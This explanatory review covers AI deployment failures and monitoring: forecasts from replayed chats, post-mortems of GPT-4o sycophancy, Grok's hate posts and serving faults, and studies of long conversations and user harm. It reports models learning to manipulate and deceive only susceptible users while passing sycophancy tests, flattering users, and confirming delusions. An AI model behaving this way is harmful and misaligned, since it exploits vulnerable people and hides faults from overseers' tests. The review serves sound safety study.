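Outside researchers can't usually replay ChatGPT conversations because they are private. Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

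Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking when tested on WildChat conversations, at about the rate seen in real use. The conversations were at least a year older than the model, so they could not have contained examples of the behaviour for it to copy. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents. WildChat is of little use for forecasting these categories, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

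OpenAI's graders could read the models' chains of thought, which outsiders generally can't. Without the chains of thought, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, which was not a statistically significant difference. For concealed uncertainty, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the chain of thought expressed uncertainty.

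Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the judge, and they acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". The ranking barely changed when o3 was the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. A better check is that the ranking agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this agreement means that everyday chats reveal something about serious misconduct or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults.

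### What a replay leaves out

The main study sampled only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, the business version of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Its rates may not hold for any of these. Temporary chats could differ, for example, because people with something to hide may well choose them.

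Replaying a single reply could also miss problems that build up as the model and the user respond to each other. This probably had little effect on the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Any effect of the model's earlier replies would be part of the prefix error, which was never large, and simulating several turns in early trials did not noticeably improve the team's estimates. The risk is greater for agents that work for hours.

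The same graders produce both the forecast and the later count, so the two can match even when both are wrong. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools, it will halve both figures and the forecast will still look accurate. Many of the misalignment grades depend on the model's chain of thought, so a future model that reasoned less openly could appear to improve in both simulation and real use.

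OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day could have 500 failures daily. Researchers could oversample dangerous conversations and correct for this afterwards, but only if the old conversations contain the right kind of request. People start asking for new things when a model becomes able to do them, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results for four fairly similar models are weak evidence of what would happen after a large jump in ability.

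OpenAI also built the models, chose the 20 behaviours, wrote the graders and holds the conversations needed to check the work. Williams and colleagues want developers to publish such forecasts with each release and later report how accurate they were. That would give outsiders specific numbers to check, if each developer leaves its measuring software unchanged until it has the results.

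## Failures introduced by updates, user feedback and serving software

A forecast made before release can go out of date when the developer retrains the model, rewrites its standing instructions or changes the serving software. This software sends each request to a machine, runs the model there and turns its probabilities into words. OpenAI's replay study found that misbehaviour rates can vary from week to week even when the model stays the same. The most detailed evidence about changes that went wrong comes from post-mortems, in which a company explains a failure after fixing it. Outsiders could not collect most of this information, but the company chooses what to disclose.

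### Training on users' approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an example, credited to Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

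The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward to the model's reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI already used several other signals, which rate things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. In simplified form, the total reward for an answer is a weighted sum:

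R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ + vu

Each r is the score from one of the existing signals and each w is its weight. The new signal, u, is the predicted or actual approval of users, and v is its weight. What matters for training is the difference in R between the answers a model might give. Suppose that on some question the existing signals together put a frank answer 0.3 ahead of a flattering one, while users prefer the flattering one by 0.4. Then:

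R(frank) − R(flattering) = 0.3 − 0.4v

Training favours the frank answer when v is below 0.75 and flattery when v is above it, even though the older signals still score both answers as before. Changes that look safe individually can also do harm together. If three changes each move the balance 0.12 towards flattery, the frank answer stays ahead after any two of them but falls behind after the third.

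These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI has not published its weights. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People usually rate an answer right after reading it, before they know whether the advice was good.

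The update's scores on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions in deciding to release the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

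A larger A/B test would probably have led to the same mistake. The original test already used real people, and one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to get. A direct test for sycophancy would have been more useful, and researchers had published some in 2023. Users noticed the flattery within days, so such a test could probably have detected it before release.

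OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days. OpenAI did not say how many people received answers from the faulty version. In its first post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, it put ChatGPT's total users at 500 million a week.

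### Models that learn whom to flatter

Earlier work had suggested that training on approval could produce a fault much harder to detect than general flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model answered messages, a second language model playing the user gave each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the team adjusted the first model to earn more approval. The messages covered therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, political questions and advice on risky choices.

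The team first assumed that every user would reward harmful answers. Within a few rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had gone through. In a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to give that encouragement to the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else.

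The reward explains why. It is an average over the two groups:

average reward = 0.02 × reward from susceptible users + 0.98 × reward from other users

A model earns the highest average approval by encouraging only the 2% of users who approve of it more for doing so, since the other 98% approve of it less. In this experiment, the model could identify the 2% from short descriptions of each user's character, some of which hinted that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the team left out the statement that these users were gullible.

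When 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A model that manipulated a small group of users could therefore still pass a sycophancy test that would have exposed GPT-4o's flattery.

The team also tried two remedies. The first, mixing in ordinary safety examples until they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. The second used a language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

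The experiments used only simulated users, some of whom the team deliberately made reward harm. Williams and colleagues consider such feedback plausible for certain minorities of users, not for people in general. The results show that a developer who trains on users' approval can't rely on average scores to protect its most dependent users, and would have to test the model on conversations that contain the same personal cues as its training data. They do not show that GPT-4o singled anyone out.

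### How a reward for one setting spread

A reward can also affect conversations the developer never intended it for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. In November 2025, after complaints that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's release.

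The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 mentioned these creatures even more often. OpenAI then found that 66.7% of the mentions of goblins came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that accounted for only 2.5% of responses, making them about 78 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere. When engineers compared answers to the same tasks, they found that the reward meant to encourage nerdiness scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without those words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

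During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reuses a model's answers as examples in later training, which strengthens any habit they contain. It retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had developed the same habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it.

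A routine comparison of word frequencies between versions could have flagged the mentions of goblins before release. Real conversations still helped identify the cause, because they showed which setting most of the mentions came from. If the reward had encouraged something less conspicuous, the company might well have taken longer to notice.

### Faults in the serving software

Answers can get worse without any change to the model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that runs Claude on several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs.

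| Fault | Period in 2025 | Effect | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August; fix in place on Anthropic's own service by 16 September | Poorer answers | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Some requests to Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1; no share published |
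| Compiler fault in choosing the next token | Late August to 12 September | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share published |

The compiler fault resulted from the longest chain of events. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude computed next-token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most likely. The software would then sometimes discard the most likely token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a second fault. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model settings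 and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

The routing fault had the widest known effect. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 50 has a 33% chance that at least one will be misrouted. The actual errors were clustered because the software tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong.

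Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month. Such faults can be hard to detect. Suppose 5% of answers are normally unsatisfactory and a fault raises that to 5.8%. A company would need to grade about 12,500 answers from before the change and 12,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If only one in ten of the affected answers were noticeably worse, it would need about 1.2 million of each.

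Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The company's privacy rules made the problem harder to investigate by limiting when engineers could read conversations that users had not reported. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them to the change. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, shows that the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models as late as 12 September.

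*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates functionality monitoring, which checks that a system still works as intended, from operational monitoring, which checks that its infrastructure provides a consistent service. Anthropic's faults did not fit clearly into either category. Their causes were in the infrastructure, but the servers kept replying, and the only symptom was worse text.

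Better tests could have caught two of the faults before they reached anyone. Software can easily search for Thai characters in answers to English questions, and Anthropic has since added such a check. Engineers could have found the compiler fault by comparing the shortcut with an exact calculation at many batch sizes, though they would have needed some reason to suspect it. The routing fault existed only in the live service, but finding it did not require access to users' private conversations. A company can continuously send its own test questions through the public service, which Anthropic now plans to do.

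### Instructions that changed Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI attributed this to the instructions that its software placed before each request. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions. They stayed in use for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code and published the new instructions.

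xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the results from Grok's account on X. xAI identified three harmful instructions. One told Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about offending people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to be engaging and reply like a human. xAI found that these led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to echo earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. The second instruction would be harmless in a friendly conversation, so a test on polite questions could easily have missed the problem.

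Testers could have found the problem by giving Grok hateful threads copied from X, but only if they tested the complete system with the instructions it would receive in deployment. xAI says it did not intend to include those instructions, so testing the approved text would not have revealed the problem.

The old instructions may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The antisemitic posts followed both changes. xAI could separate their effects, but its published summary names only the three old lines and doesn't give rates of harmful posts with and without them.

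Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* also quotes the company as saying that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The change made that night was indeed separate from the model. But a model with stronger training against hate speech might have refused to follow the same instructions, so the model was still part of the reason for the harm.

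xAI did not publish the number of posts or of people who saw them. Because Grok replies in public, its audience included people who had never asked it anything. Turkey blocked some of its content after it insulted President Erdoğan, as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports.

### Small changes to coding agents

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is the most informative comparable post-mortem from 2026. It covers three changes Anthropic made to Claude Code in March and April, each of which made the agent seem worse for a different reason.

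On 4 March Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude did by default, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its tests had correctly detected a slight loss of ability, along with much shorter waits. The company misjudged which of the two mattered more to users, something it could only have learned from them, and reversed the change on 7 April after they complained.

The second change contained a programming error. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, which gives it a record of why it made each edit. To save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once. From 26 March, the software instead deleted it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff did not catch the error. Two unrelated experiments made it harder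 to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the error and the older Opus 4.6 did not, so review by the newer model might have prevented the failure.

The third change was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Anthropic introduced it on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. It then ran a broader set of tests, removing instructions one line at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. This is the clearest case of a fault that more testing would have prevented, because the test that revealed it did not depend on real users. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad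 set of tests for every change to these instructions and to introduce risky changes gradually. It did not say how many people any of the three changes affected.

Investigations of this kind don't always find a main cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week in which an OpenAI team investigated complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. The team found slightly weaker results on some older hardware, and a loss of accuracy when Codex repeatedly summarised a long session to save space. It also found a fault that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It concluded that there was probably no single large problem. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch claims to have reported, in January 2026, a fault that shipped on 1 October 2025 and that the team had missed. This doesn't establish that the fault caused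 the earlier complaints.

As part of its investigation, the Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn pieces of software on or off for particular users, and planned to remove 80 more. Twenty flags allow more than a million combinations, too many for any company to test, so users will sometimes be the first to run one. Removing flags reduces the number of untested combinations. OpenAI's improved feedback tool makes the remaining faults easier to trace by tying each complaint to the exact software and hardware behind it.

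## Long conversations, reliance and loss of skill

A system can cause harm without any change to its weights, instructions or software. Each reply in a conversation depends on the ones before it, so a small mistake can grow. People who use a system for months may come to depend on it, or lose skills they no longer practise. A test with one prompt and one graded answer can't detect any of this. Researchers understand long conversations much better than the effects on users, because they can rerun a conversation many times and change one thing at a time, but they usually can't tell how somebody would have fared without the chatbot.

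### Tasks explained a piece at a time

People often explain what they want over several messages, while most benchmarks give the model all the information in one. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of this difference. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one, the model must work out how long Jay will need to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then reveals one fact per message. A second language model played the user.

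A model that answers before it is told about the melting will answer three hours. The right answer is five, because eight of Jay's snowballs melt every hour, so the model then has to abandon its first answer. Models were often bad at this. They guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and relied on it even after new information contradicted it.

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, with ten runs of each instruction in each format. As a check, they also gave the models all the pieces in a single message, which would show whether splitting the instruction had lost information. These are the average scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study:

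| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower on average when the pieces came one at a time. The paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a 28% drop, but the detailed results support the 39% figure.

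The repeated runs let Laban and Hayashi separate a model's ability from its consistency:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On a typical instruction, a model's good and bad runs were about 50 points apart, so a developer who tries such a conversation once and sees it succeed has learned little about what the next user will get. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words still left a gap of about 30 points.

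In a smaller experiment with two models, the loss appeared even when the user spread the information over only two messages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants, and report that a method meant to correct this misreading greatly reduced the loss. One of Laban and Hayashi's experiments partly supports this explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when the user restated everything at the end. But it scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in one message at the start, so its earlier wrong answers probably still lowered its score.

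Laban and Hayashi think real conversations go worse than their simulated ones, which always ended with enough information to solve the task. They may be wrong, because a real user can also tell the model it has misunderstood, or start again. The models they tested are now old, so the size of the loss may have changed. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading systems.

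### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It said that ChatGPT might, for example, correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI published this on the day it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The admission is credible because OpenAI could examine its own records and had little to gain from making it. But the company didn't say how often the safeguards failed or after how many messages.

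That October, OpenAI said its newer models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations that it had picked because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI also graded the conversations itself. In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI still describes covering longer interactions as work in progress.

Outside researchers have found similar problems in open models. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that between 85% and 100% of the models' first replies were safe, similar to results on single-prompt benchmarks, but that failures emerged when a hostile user kept pressing. Earlier tests of this kind typically lasted only three to ten turns, whereas a Belgian man who died by suicide had been talking to a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks. The 2026 study measures resistance to attack, so it doesn't show how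 often safeguards fail for people who aren't trying to break them.

A long conversation also gives a model more chances to fail, even if its failure rate per reply stays the same. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests that involved a clear risk, such as suicide or self-harm. At that rate, if failures are independent, a conversation with 20 such requests would have about a 25% chance of including at least one inappropriate reply. To show that safeguards weaken during a conversation, researchers therefore have to compare the failure rate of late replies with that of early ones, rather than rely on a higher failure rate for whole conversations.

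Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) sets out how the company thinks developers should design tests of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that people get harmful information out of a model gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Anthropic also counts it as a failure if a model simply declines to engage with a person in crisis, which a test that measured only refusals would score as a success.

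According to Business Standard, Anthropic tests a model by having another model play the user and react to its answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. In one example, the user prepares a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could seem harmless on its own, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user intends to exploit lonely people.

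Failing a whole conversation for one bad reply makes sense when the reply contains dangerous instructions, since the user will already have read them. It makes less sense when the user is in distress, because a model can often make up for a clumsy early reply. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a more detailed method. At each message from a simulated user, a language model rates the risk on a five-step scale from none to an actual suicide attempt. It also rates whether the chatbot recognised the risk fully, partly or not at all, so researchers can see whether the chatbot still recognises the risk as it grows. The conversations last 20 turns because most early trials had settled into a pattern by about the fifteenth. Conversations with real people may not settle so quickly, and some people come back every day for months.

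### Distress among ChatGPT's users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress when they use ChatGPT. The last column is based on 800 million weekly users, roughly the number at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
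| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The figure for suicidal users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

These figures are useful for deciding how much care a company should take. Even if ChatGPT handled 99% of the people with signs of suicidal planning well, it would fail about 12,000 of them every week. But the figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, because they count what users wrote, and many people are suicidal without using a chatbot. A large US government survey in 2023 found that about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since one is yearly and covers Americans while the other is weekly and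 covers ChatGPT's users worldwide, but 0.15% a week isn't obviously higher than one would expect.

The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 for psychosis, the false cases alone would exceed OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%. OpenAI warned that small differences in definition could change the numbers considerably.

OpenAI published the estimates with an update to GPT-5 that more than 170 clinicians had advised on. On difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new version's answers met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who graded answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which suggests that even experts don't always know what a chatbot should say. OpenAI did not show that the improved answers left the people who received them better off.

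### Emotional use and loneliness

To find out whether chatbots cause harm, researchers would ideally choose at random who uses them. In a trial published in March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomized only how people used ChatGPT. They asked all 981 adults in the trial to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of subject. The participants answered questions about their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

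The assigned conditions had small and mixed effects. People assigned voice initially seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned text, but this advantage shrank among people who used ChatGPT a lot. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier at the end than those who could talk about anything, though they tended to be less dependent.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much time to spend, so time spent was not randomised. Someone whose relationship breaks down in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more for the same reason. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial doesn't remove this problem. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it makes people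 lonelier than not using it. A trial that set daily limits at random would better test the effect of time spent with ChatGPT.

Vulnerable people may well seek out chatbots, especially if they have nobody else to talk to, and some may benefit. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to a waiting list or to four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Those who used Therabot improved more. The trial does show that discussing distress with a language model isn't harmful in itself, but staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the result may not apply to somebody who uses a general-purpose chatbot without supervision.

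### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that hid the conversations from the researchers. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own or their actions don't fit their values. Relying on help is therefore not disempowering in itself. For example, a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS has lost a skill but can still get where she wants to go.

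A transcript rarely shows a person's true values, so the team mostly rated a conversation's potential to disempower someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential.

In the sample, 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. This "severe" category includes cases where Claude gave fabricated information, as well as cases involving delusions. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

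The rates behind these averages differ widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A person who uses Claude mainly to discuss a troubled marriage therefore runs a much higher risk than the overall rate.

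The ratings may not be very accurate. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The initial screening also missed just over 10% of the conversations that should have gone on to the second stage.

The descriptions of these conversations are in some ways more informative than the rates. In one group, which ran for 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users described being watched or persecuted and Claude confirmed it. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and the users' theories became more elaborate. Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion usually came from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and less often from inventing something. In most of the groups they examined,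 the problem got worse as conversations went on. A test that asked Claude once whether a stranger was following the user might well miss this problem.

Users often took an active part. Some repeatedly asked Claude to confirm their suspicions. Others had it write their romantic messages and tell them when to send them, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and seemed to copy the text word for word. This makes it harder to tell how much Claude contributed, since someone determined to find support for a belief might have found it elsewhere.

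The team also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. In 0.018%, they had taken actions that didn't fit their values, and some regretted sending messages that Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say that they regret its advice. But a user who acts on a false belief may have held it before the conversation and might have acted on it anyway. The study is good evidence that Claude sometimes reinforces such beliefs, but it has no comparison group and covers only single conversations, so it can't show how many people would have been better off without Claude.

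In a separate dataset of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Training on approval could therefore encourage this behaviour, much as OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o encouraged flattery. The share of rated conversations with such potential also seems to have risen between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around then, but the kind of users who leave ratings may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

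### Medical advice from a model that knows the answer

People can also get poor results from a capable model in a single sitting. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems, written by doctors, and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently they should seek care. The researchers randomly assigned some to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest to use whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine.

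When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions. The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

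In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but usually alongside others, and many people did not pick the right one. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

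Because the researchers assigned people at random, the trial shows that access to these models did not help people judge these cases, even though the models could solve most of them alone. It doesn't show how often people come to harm, because the participants were acting out a script and weren't ill. All three models are also much less capable than current ones, which may be better at asking for missing details.

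A developer would not have learned about this from better medical benchmark scores. The Oxford team also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were a poor predictor of how the real people would do. Anthropic and others who test long conversations with simulated users could be misled in the same way, since a simulated user may explain itself more clearly than a frightened person would.

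In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) cite a review of more than 760 papers on language models in health, which found that researchers concentrated on accuracy and paid too little attention to safety and practical use. The team, most of whom work at Google, want developers to test models on specific tasks such as checking symptoms, run small trials before a wide release and keep measuring afterwards. Because users' phrasing changes with experience, the results of even a good trial with first-time users may not hold for the same users a year later.

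Language models have done better when professionals used them. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits in 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool that used a language model to check their notes and warn them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The clinicians could judge the model's suggestions, and they didn't have to ask good questions because the tool read their notes, so it avoided much of what went wrong in the Oxford study.

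### Skill without the tool

A tool that helps people while they use it might still leave them worse off when it is unavailable. The most widely cited evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, in which doctors used an AI system that marks possible growths on the video. The system doesn't converse, so the study bears only indirectly on language models.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using the system in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The difference of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had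 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

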